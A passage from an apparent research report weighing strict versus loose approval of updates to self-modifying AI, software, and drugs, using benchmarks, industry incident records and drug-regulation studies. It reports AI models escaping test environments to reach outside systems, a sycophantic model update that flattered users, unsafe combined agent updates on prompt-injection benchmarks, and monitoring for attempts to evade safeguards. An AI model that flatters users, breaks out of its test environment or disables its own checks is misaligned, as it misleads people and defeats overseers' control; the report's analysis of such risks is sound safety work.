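| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
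| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

In the groups of three, each update was safe on its own and in every pair, so even a gate that tested all pairs would have missed the problem. The rates came from one language model and depend heavily on how the researchers chose the combinations. They do not show how often an agent would run into such failures in normal use.

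Raising the threshold for each change does not detect these failures, because each change is safe on its own. But a strict gate can make them rarer by reducing the number of adopted changes. Twenty adopted changes form 190 pairs, while ten form 45. If 1.5% of pairs were unsafe, the average number of unsafe pairs would fall from 2.9 to 0.7. The growth calculations omit this benefit because they treat each change separately.

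Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent has ten versions each of its memory entries, instructions and tools, there are 1,300 combinations that mix at least two of these parts, and one new memory entry adds 120 more. With 50 of each, there are 132,500 combinations, and one new memory entry adds 2,600 more.

Zhang and colleagues therefore moved part of the check from approval to use. Their monitor keeps a map of combinations that might matter and checks an action only if it involves one of them. On the banking tasks, it reduced the unsafe pairs from 22 to two. Re-testing the whole harness after each update left six. Checking every action left only one but added 104 seconds per task, compared with 33 for the monitor. In this case, the monitor was much faster than checking every action and nearly as safe, and the agent completed about as many tasks.

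Removing a bad change later may not be enough if other changes are based on it. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, an agent learned a faulty method for resolving conflicts between versions of code and then based two further methods on it. After the researchers removed the original, the other two remained and caused failures on four of seven related tasks. An operator who relies on rollback would need to record which earlier changes each new change is based on.

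### How much improvement strictness gave up

The experiments use different scores, but they can be compared by how much of the looser rule's improvement the stricter rule kept. For Feng and colleagues, the table uses average sensitivity over the run and measures improvement relative to never updating.

| Experiment | Looser rule | Stricter rule | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZayxShawn, large gain, largest model | Keep any higher score | Betting test | 137% |
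| Wu and colleagues, integration problems | 5% limit per change | 5% limit per run | Nearly 100% |
| Wu and colleagues, gains of 0.25 | 5% limit per change | 5% limit per run | 96% |
| ZayxShawn, smaller gain | Keep any higher score | Betting test | 78% |
| Feng and colleagues, growing data | Approve everything | Compare with all, fixed limit | 72% |
| Feng and colleagues, four-point gains | Approve everything | Compare with all, fixed limit | 66% |
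| Wu and colleagues, gains of 0.10 | 5% limit per change | 5% limit per run | 26% |

Strict rules gave up little improvement when gains were large enough to show clearly in the available tests. They gave up the most when gains were small and the gate could not collect more evidence. Results also depended on the quality of the proposals, as the growth model predicts. Approving everything worked best when nearly every medical update helped, but it made the software useless when the updates steadily got worse. An operator could therefore learn a lot by thoroughly testing a sample of proposals, including rejected ones, before choosing a rule.

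Evidence is easy to collect for most of these tasks. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, and a computer can check thousands in minutes. But if a change affects how an agent advises people over several months, each observation takes that long, and even a large gain may be hard to confirm. Strict gates could then reject more good changes than they did in most of these experiments. A looser gate would rely on the same weak evidence, though, and would also accept more bad changes.

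The experiments were also short compared with the decades over which a system might modify itself. ZayxShawn used three to five runs per setting, and the simulations by Wu and colleagues had 40 rounds each. Several researchers tested gates they had designed, and some chose the settings that suited their tasks. Their gates may do worse on tasks that other people choose.

None of the experiments included a change that could end the process or do lasting damage outside it, so they measured the gains lost to strictness much better than the harm it can prevent. In the simulation with gains of 0.10, the looser gate's total advantage over 2,000 runs was about 180, and it adopted one harmful change. That change would have had to do about 1,800 times as much damage as it did to cancel the advantage. A bad prompt edit in a test environment does far less harm than that, but a change that lets a system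 disable its own safeguards could do that much.

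## The record of software and AI model updates

Software companies approve many changes every day and record the ones they later withdraw. Unlike benchmark experiments, these records include outages and thefts. However, companies usually have reasons for choosing a strict or lenient approval rule, so it is hard to tell which results the rule itself caused.

### Approval by outside boards

The best-known evidence against formal approval comes from *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a survey of almost 1,000 software professionals by DORA, a research group now part of Google Cloud. DORA sorted respondents into four groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes caused failures, and how quickly service recovered. The low performers, about 12% of respondents, typically released software between once a month and once every six months. About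 half of their changes caused problems, compared with at most 15% in the other groups.

In DORA's survey, respondents whose significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with fewer failures.

Part of the 2.6 figure follows from the definitions, because two of the four measures are about speed and slow approval delays releases. The result on failures is more informative, since the boards exist to prevent them. DORA also found support for the explanation that extra approvals slow releases down, so teams put more changes into each one. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a release with 10 changes has about a 10% chance of failing, and one with 100 changes has about a 63% chance. Grouping the same changes into larger releases doesn't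 alter the expected number of faulty changes, but it takes longer to find the faulty change in a larger release.

The survey cannot show that boards cause poor performance, because DORA questioned each respondent only once. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Suppose two-thirds of low performers had set up a board after such problems, and 40% of the other organisations had one anyway. Organisations with boards would then be 2.6 times as likely as those without to be low performers, even if boards had no effect. DORA also recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so most of them probably already knew and liked frequent, small releases.

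Later surveys have the same weakness. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) links effective change management to automated tests and less manual approval, but capable organisations may find all three easier to achieve. In a newer DORA survey, Google Cloud (2025) reports that teams using more AI tend to have less stable software, and argues that more changes cause instability where automated tests are weak and feedback is slow.

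This evidence does not justify approving every change. DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change and that automated tests catch faults early. This process is quicker than review by a board, and the colleague probably knows the code better.

### Blocking only the riskiest changes

Meta's records show more clearly what extra strictness achieves. The company used to hold back most changes during busy periods such as Black Friday, a practice called a code freeze. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), Abreu, Murali and colleagues tested a model that instead predicts which changes are likely to cause a severe fault. The first two columns below show how many past faults the model would have caught. The last column, calculated from them, shows how much each further step of strictness adds.

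| Changes blocked | Severe faults caught | Extra faults caught per extra 1% of changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 3.7% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 1.8% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 1.4% |
| All | 100% | 0.3% |

Suppose, for illustration, that one change in 1,000 causes a severe fault. Blocking the riskiest 5% of changes delays about 270 changes for each fault prevented. Extending the block to the safer half delays about 3,200 more changes for each additional fault prevented. A full freeze makes sense only if a severe fault does more than 3,200 times the damage of delaying an ordinary change. That could be true on the busiest shopping day of the year, but it is unlikely in a normal week.

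A better model can catch more faults while blocking the same share of changes. A language model that Abreu and colleagues trained on past faults caught about 42% of faults when blocking 10% of changes, compared with 28% for a weaker model.

Meta now uses a risk model during its code freezes. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu et al., 2025) reports that the model held back only 16% of changes in the winter of 2023. Engineers released 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze, and outages fell by 52%. Outages per change therefore fell by about two-thirds, although other improvements during the year may have contributed.

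Meta has since started approving some changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines fixed rules, the risk score and a language model that reads the code. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released over 331,000 of them. Each automated source of changes has its own record. A set of instructions for Meta's coding agent qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and it can release only a limited number of changes per day.

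Meta also loosened this gate, raising the risk-score limit from the lowest 25% of scores to the lowest 50% for some sources. Changes that went through the system were reverted a third as often as others and caused incidents a fiftieth as often, but only changes that already look safe are eligible. In the 2024 figures, changes in the safer half caused severe faults less than a fifth as often as those in the riskier half, before any difference in review. Adams and colleagues give no separate results for the changes that only the looser limit let through, so their figures do not show how much risk the loosening added.

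### When to install a security patch

A security patch is a software update that fixes a weakness attackers could use. Installing it early risks damage if the patch is faulty, but waiting gives attackers more time. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) modelled this choice and collected data on how long it took to discover that patches were faulty.

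LWN's *When should one apply security patches?* describes a model by Beattie and colleagues that compares two expected losses. The expected loss from patching is the probability that the patch is faulty multiplied by the loss from installing a faulty patch. It falls over time as other users find faults and the supplier corrects them. The expected loss from waiting is the probability of a break-in multiplied by the loss it would cause, and it rises as attackers learn about the weakness. The operator should install the patch when the expected loss from waiting overtakes the expected loss from patching. With their data, Beattie and colleagues found that the best times were 10 and 30 days after release.

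Shostack, one of the paper's authors, later summarised the data: suppliers replaced about one patch in six, mostly within 30 days. An invented example shows how the best delay depends on the threat. Suppose one patch in six is faulty, half of the remaining faults come to light every ten days, and a break-in does ten times as much damage as a faulty patch. The delay with the smallest total expected loss is then:

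| Chance of a break-in per day without the patch | Best time to install |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | After 35 days |
| 0.05% | After 12 days |
| 0.12% or more | Immediately |

The delays from 2002 are therefore not a general rule. If attackers now exploit new weaknesses faster than they did then, the best delay is shorter.

Waiting also works only if other people install the patch first. If every operator waited 30 days, nobody would discover the patch's faults in that time, and their systems would all remain exposed to attackers. When an AI system modifies itself, the change may apply to that system alone. In that case, its operator can't learn from earlier users and has to test the change or try it on a small scale.

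### Equifax and CrowdStrike

Two well-known failures show what can happen when an update arrives too late or reaches everyone too soon.

| | Equifax, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Staff left an available fix uninstalled | The company sent a faulty update to all its customers at once |
| Time | Attackers started stealing data 67 days after the fix came out | The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes |
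| Damage | Theft of about 147 million people's data | Crashes on about 8.5 million computers |
| Recovery | Nobody could take the data back | Staff could restore the computers, often by hand |

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, used the program Apache Struts on a website where consumers could dispute errors in their records. The developers of Struts released a fix for a security weakness on 7 March 2017. According to the US Government Accountability Office, attackers found the weakness on Equifax's site three days later and began stealing data in May.

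No approval gate rejected the fix at Equifax, though people often use this case to argue against slow approval. Equifax told its staff to install the fix within 48 hours, but the mailing list was out of date, so the message did not reach the people responsible. A later scan also failed to find the vulnerable software. The case still shows that keeping an existing version can do unrecoverable harm.

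CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent out new data for detecting attacks. A bug in an automated checker let through a faulty file, which crashed computers as soon as they loaded it. Many crashed again on every restart and could not download the correction, so someone had to repair each one in person. Withdrawing the update quickly did not fix these computers, a problem the section on waiting examined in more detail.

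CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither precaution covered these data files, which the company treated as routine. If it had sent the file to 1% of computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for such files.

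Attackers could also use an hour's delay against the computers still waiting for the update. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. If, hypothetically, one update in 10,000 caused an outage that size, the first stage would save those companies over $500,000 per update on average. For most updates, getting slightly newer protection an hour earlier is probably worth less than that. It could be worth more when an attack is already spreading, but the operator could then shorten the first stage to a few minutes, since this fault appeared immediately.

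Staging could also have suited Equifax. An operator with an urgent fix can install it on a few servers the same day and on the rest within two or three days. This is much faster than waiting the 10 or 30 days that Beattie and colleagues recommend, and it does not depend on anyone else finding the faults.

### What happens when AI writes the code

AI tools have greatly increased the number of changes that reviewers have to assess. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The study covers 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

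| | Before or early in the period | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Share accepted | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. AI-written changes also did not need follow-up bug fixes unusually often.

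These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They do not show that human review was unnecessary, because the company replaced much of it with automated review. Revert counts also miss faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. And although the share of changes reverted stayed constant, the total number of changes grew, so there were more reverts. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold.

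Human review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Reviewers wrote about half as many comments per line of code as in early 2024.

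Some developers no longer want humans to review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In the paper's survey, developers said that AI reviewers improved speed and quality, but those who used them found it no easier to keep up with the volume.

### How much review holds back releases

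More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people. The following increases are for agents that write code alongside a developer, measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Type of output | Increase |
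|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 109% |
| Pull requests created | 65% |
| Releases | 20% |

Lines of code increased 8.4-fold but releases only 1.2-fold, so the increase shrank by a factor of about seven between code and release. Approval can't account for this whole gap, because a reviewer sees a change only after the developer has created a pull request. The increase shrank by a factor of 5.1 before the pull request and 1.4 afterwards. On a log scale, only 16% of the decline came after the pull request.

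Lines of code may be a poor starting point, because AI tools tend to write longer code for the same task. If the decline is measured from commits instead, 58% of it came after the pull request. Review's share could be smaller, since the later steps also include deciding what to release, preparing it and fixing problems. It could be larger if developers who expect a long review queue don't bother to propose changes.

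With earlier tools that only completed the line a developer was typing, pull requests rose by 11% and releases by 10%. Almost all of the shrinkage in the gain from one stage of development to the next came before any reviewer was involved.

Release counts are also an imperfect measure, since one release can contain twice as many improvements as another. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap among users. The number of new apps rose in most of the app stores they studied, while total use of new apps did not. If few people want the extra software, approving it faster would bring little benefit. The same could be true of an AI system that generates thousands of self-modifications, most of which make no difference to its users.

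### An AI update that users liked

OpenAI had to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though the update had passed its tests. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million active users according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please people. It flattered them and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

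OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the decision. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is a real-world example of the combined failures that Zhang and colleagues produced in experiments.

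OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release started on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted around five days.

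A staged release would have contained CrowdStrike's fault, but it did not help OpenAI. A crash is obvious on the first computer, whereas users may enjoy flattery and rate it highly. A larger trial with the same ratings would only have measured their approval more precisely. OpenAI needed a different measurement, as in Lonkar's simulations of a biased evaluator, and its expert testers had supplied a rough one.

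Since then, OpenAI has added tests for sycophancy and said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the measured results are good. This will prevent some mistakes but also hold back good updates. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Blocking every update that makes them uneasy would stop 6 bad updates and 18 good ones.

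An update that makes testers uneasy would then still have a 75% chance of being good. If a bad update does four times as much harm as a good one does good, that chance needs to be at least 80% to justify a release, so OpenAI should not release the update yet. But the decision is close, and spending a few days testing for the testers' specific concern would be better than releasing or abandoning the update now.

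### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came from problems that appeared before release. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that could work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to build new tests.

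The pause in August was larger. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had gained access to outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

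Some work stayed on hold longer. When OpenAI announced the measures on 18 August, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had evidence from smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also held many other jobs until it had moved them to upgraded systems, starting with safety research.

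Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule for later incidents. Automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the training run or test if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A run with one false alarm a week that took four hours to resolve would lose about 2.4% of its training time, which seems a modest sacrifice for limiting a break-in.

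OpenAI also extended its monitoring to more of the work models do with software tools. According to Help Net Security, programs called classifiers check a model's activity each time it produces a small piece of text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get around safeguards.

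Even so, the new rule allows up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause, and a fast agent could do a lot in that time. Staff could shorten the delay by pausing first and investigating afterwards, but then every false alarm would stop the training run.

These incidents also weaken the assumption behind many approval gates that a candidate can do no harm until someone adopts it. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, mentions a model Meta was developing that hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly. Testing a model with this ability for longer provides more evidence but also more opportunities for harm, so the test environment needs its own safeguards.

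The August pause in training lasted two weeks, but it may have set OpenAI's models back by more or less than that, because staff could do other work during the pause and the largest run was still on hold afterwards. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the lost progress, and no one can observe the break-ins that the new safeguards may have prevented. The loss also depends on whether competitors kept going, as explained in the section on rivals.

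### Why rejected improvements leave so little trace

A rejected improvement goes unnoticed unless someone tests it later. Operating records add to this problem because engineers revert harmful changes and often report what went wrong, but they have no comparable results to record for a change that never ran.

This gap in the records can be large. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the reported acceptance rates imply that unmerged pull requests per developer rose from about two a month to between six and seven. Some were faulty, and developers probably abandoned or replaced others. The study counts the merged changes that people later reverted, but it cannot count the unmerged ones that would have helped.

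Memory adds to the imbalance because, as Shostack observed, administrators remember bad patches but forget good ones. Managers who judge an approval process by its incidents will therefore tend to make it stricter after each one, as DORA found that organisations do. They have no similar list of missed improvements to prompt them to loosen it.

Companies occasionally change a rule and learn what the old one was blocking. Meta (2025) reports that its engineers released more than 10,000 changes during a major event in 2024 that an ordinary freeze would have held back, with "minimal production impact", so most of the changes that earlier freezes stopped were probably harmless. Meta does not say how useful the changes were, so the figure shows how many the freeze delayed unnecessarily but not how much value was lost.

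An operator can estimate how many improvements its approval process rejects by testing a random sample of the rejected changes. Suppose the process rejects 1,000 self-modifications in a year, and the operator tests 50 of them in a careful trial. If 20 help, the best estimate is that 400 of the 1,000 would have helped, with a plausible range of about 260 to 540. The sample has to be random because engineers who choose which changes to reconsider will pick the most promising ones and overestimate the loss.

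Trying rejected changes on real users is reasonable only when mistakes are recoverable. When they are not, the operator can run the rejected version in shadow mode or test it in a sealed environment. Neither method can reveal benefits or harms that appear only after people have used a system for months.

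## The record of drug approval, medical algorithms and automated driving

Regulators of medicines, medical software and cars also decide which changes reach the public. Researchers in these fields have tried to estimate the lives and money lost to excessive caution, but every estimate involves guesses about improvements that arrived late or never.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug rules

Thalidomide is the best-known example used to argue for strict drug approval. Companies in Europe and elsewhere sold it as a sedative around 1960, and thousands of women who took it early in pregnancy had babies with severe deformities. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) blocked it because the manufacturer had not tested it adequately. But companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for experiments, with almost no supervision. The political scientist Seidman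 writes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that about 20,000 American patients received thalidomide this way, and that ten babies had deformities as a result.

Until 1962, manufacturers had to show only that a drug was safe, and the FDA had a limited time to object. That year Congress also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over tests on people.

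The thalidomide case supports some of these rules better than others. Control over experiments might have protected some of the 20,000 patients. But the FDA had kept the drug off the market under the old law, so the case provides little evidence on whether manufacturers should have to prove that a drug works. The Cato Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, quotes two drug researchers who argue that the 1962 rules would not have stopped thalidomide. Seidman concludes instead that the old system depended on luck and Kelsey's courage.

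Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what patients lost under the new rules. The number of drugs with a new active ingredient fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. A model that Peltzman fitted to the earlier years predicted about 41 a year without the new law. For 1970, the estimated annual effects were:

- a loss of $300–400 million because there were fewer useful new drugs
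- a loss of about $50 million from higher prices, because old drugs faced less competition
- a saving of at most $100–150 million, and probably less than half of that, on ineffective drugs

The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5–10% on all drug purchases.

This estimate depends on judging a drug's value by its sales. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. They barely fell over four years, so Peltzman concluded that most of the drugs had been worth buying. But Seidman notes that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. A useless drug for an illness that usually clears up by itself could keep selling for years.

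A comparison with Britain suggests that the law caused most, but perhaps not all, of the decline. The number of new American drugs relative to British ones fell by 54% between 1960–61 and 1966–71, while Peltzman estimated from his model that the law caused a 66% fall. The British comparison may understate the effect, since the American rules also discouraged British companies that sold drugs in both countries.

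Peltzman also examined whether the new rules mainly stopped bad drugs. In ratings by the American Medical Association, 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 from 1964–70 were doubtful, meaning unproven or no better than a cheaper alternative. If the same shares applied to all new drugs, the drop in numbers meant about 19 fewer effective drugs and 7 fewer doubtful ones a year. That is worthwhile only if a doubtful drug does at least 2.8 times as much harm as an effective one does good.

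A drug that only wastes money would rarely do that much harm, but one like thalidomide could do far more. The 1973 estimate does not cover safety, which Peltzman addressed in a separate study. He compared rare disasters with delays to major advances and concluded that counting both increased the loss. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative because nobody knows how often either would happen.

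### Weighing both errors for each disease

The same approval standard can be too strict for one disease and too loose for another. Drug trials usually limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would minimise the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. It was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. An earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gives 27.9% and 1.2%.

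The earlier version measures harm per patient on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (death). The harm of approving an ineffective drug is 0.07, based on national figures for the side effects of medical treatment. The harm of rejecting an effective drug equals the severity of the disease, a combined measure of deaths and disability, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. The calculation also includes harm during the trial, because some patients receive an ineffective drug and a larger trial delays an effective one for everybody. It assumes that half of the drugs tested work, then finds the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

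For a trial of any given size, the best rule is to approve a drug if the results make the probability that it works higher than

0.07/(0.07 + severity).

This is the threshold for a single decision, L/(G + L), with L = 0.07 and the severity as G. The table gives this threshold and the resulting limit on false acceptance for several diseases:

| Disease | Severity | Approve if probability that it works exceeds | Patients in each half of the trial | Best limit on false acceptance |
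|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 25% | 1,724 | 6.4% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The 27.9% figure reflects both a lower threshold and a smaller trial. If the pancreatic cancer trial were as large as the prostate cancer trial, only about 5% of ineffective drugs would pass the same threshold. Much of the extra tolerance for ineffective drugs therefore comes from deciding sooner.

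The same calculation, run in reverse, shows that the usual 2.5% limit in a trial with 90% power is best only if a false acceptance does about three times as much harm per patient as a false rejection. That ratio is hard to defend for a disease that kills most patients within a few years.

However, the result for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that rejecting an effective drug does as much harm as rejecting a cure. If the drug removed only a tenth of the disease's burden, the best limit in a trial of the same size would be about 8%. The other is that half of all tested drugs work. If one in ten did, the best limit would also be about 8%. With both changes, it would be 1.4%, and the usual 2.5% would be too loose even for pancreatic cancer.

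An article from the free-market organisation FEE makes the opposite criticism. It argues that the calculation understates the losses from caution because it assumes a fixed supply of new drugs, even though expensive trials discourage companies from developing them. Peltzman's figures suggest that this effect could be large.

### Cancer drugs approved early

Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval programme has let some drugs reach patients before anyone knows whether they lengthen life. A company first shows an effect on a substitute measure, such as how often tumours shrink. It must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

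*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs between 2012 and 2020 for 90 newly approved uses before those uses were given regular approval or withdrawn. It estimates that these patients gained about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of roughly five months each.

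Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the gain, while 41 produced none and four shortened lives. About 17% of the patients received drugs for uses that later lost their approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. A common upper limit in the US is $150,000 per healthy year of life. If Medicare could have bought years of life at that price elsewhere, the same money would have bought about 134,000.

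Naci and colleagues assumed that a drug with no survival data did not extend patients' lives, so they may have missed some benefits. They also did not measure whether patients felt better or worse during treatment.

Confirmatory trials can take years. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied 166 early approvals from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, typically after 3.1 years, and 30 had been withdrawn, typically after 3.8 years. Only 34 of the 102 conversions came with evidence of longer survival.

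How good this record looks depends on which drugs count as good. If every conversion counts as a success, patients in the completed cases got about 2.8 years of early access to good drugs for every year of access to bad ones. Early approval was then worthwhile unless a bad drug did more than about 2.8 times as much harm per year as a good drug did good. If only drugs with proven survival gains count, patients got one year of access to good drugs for every five years of access to the others. Early approval was then worthwhile only if the others did less than a fifth as much harm per year as the good drugs did good. This rough calculation treats typical times as averages and all uses as equally common.

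The FDA can also be too lenient when it converts early approvals to regular ones. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) describes a study of 46 cancer drugs that received early approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA converted 63% of them, but only 43% of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit after more than five years.

A mistaken drug approval can last for years. In June 2020, the FDA gave early approval to Zepzelca for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown after chemotherapy. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that patients in the confirmatory trial lived a median of 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on older chemotherapy. Serious side effects were less common with Zepzelca, at 35% compared with 64%. The FDA withdrew the approval for this use in September 2026, more than six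 years after granting it.

Such delays are common for drugs that the FDA approved based on trials without a comparison group. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examines 23 such approvals that were later withdrawn. Withdrawal took five years on average and ten at the longest.

Starting the confirmatory trial before approval helps drugs convert to regular approval sooner. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion typically took 2.8 years when the trial was already under way at approval and 5.6 years when it was not. A company has less reason to hurry once it can sell the drug, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it. Part of the difference may also arise because companies start trials sooner for promising drugs. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require an early start.

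Other promised studies also run late. In 2021, the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its experts thought the safety data too limited. The FDA required another safety study, of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that only 21 had joined by autumn 2025. The FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug may have caused.

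An operator who adopts a self-modification on the condition that it is tested later faces the same problem. The condition protects users only if someone collects the evidence and acts on it. A system that automatically returns to the old version on a fixed date, unless the evidence has arrived by then, would be safer than one that relies on someone to withdraw the change.

AI developers also rely on substitute measures, and a benchmark score may predict usefulness no better than tumour shrinkage predicts survival. But drugs are easier to test. Researchers can randomly assign separate patients to each treatment, and a tumour cannot behave differently because it is in a trial, as an AI agent might. A drug's formula stays the same for years, while an agent might change itself many times before a long trial ends. The harm from a bad drug is also usually limited to the people who take it, whereas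 a modification that helps attackers can harm people who never used the system. These differences call for more caution with some self-modifications than with drugs. But an operator can run thousands of copies of an agent overnight and restore an old version in minutes, so approval can be much faster when the harm is small.

### Medical algorithms that need updating

Software that diagnoses patients is closer to self-modifying AI than a drug is, since its makers can retrain it as often as they like. Makers have traditionally locked each model, so that it gives the same answer to the same data until they release a new version. Locking simplifies approval, because the evidence that a regulator reviews applies to one version. A model that kept learning after approval might soon behave differently from the version in the trial.

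However, a locked model can become less accurate as its surroundings change, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner, treats older patients or adopts a better drug. In Feng's hospital records, discussed earlier, the error of a model that was never updated rose by about a quarter.

The loss from a slow review depends on how suddenly accuracy falls. Suppose a model assesses 100,000 patients a year and each update needs a six-month review. If accuracy falls steadily by one percentage point a year, the delay leaves the model half a point less accurate, which causes about 500 extra mistakes a year. If a new scanner lowers accuracy by ten points overnight, the six-month wait causes 5,000 extra mistakes. A hospital could avoid many of these by switching the model off, but patients would then lose its benefits.

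Retraining has its own risks. Suppose a model warns doctors about patients who would otherwise have a 40% chance of dying, and the better treatment they receive as a result lowers this to 10%. The new records show that 90% of these patients survived. A model retrained on those records without allowing for the treatment might rate such patients as low-risk and stop warning doctors about them. Medical software can therefore influence the data that its makers use to test it, even though it has no aims of its own.

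As a compromise, the FDA now lets makers of AI-enabled devices submit a predetermined change control plan, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. After the FDA reviews the plan together with the device, the maker can make the significant changes described in the plan without a new application or further review. The FDA published its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

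The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and installing them
- an assessment of their likely effects

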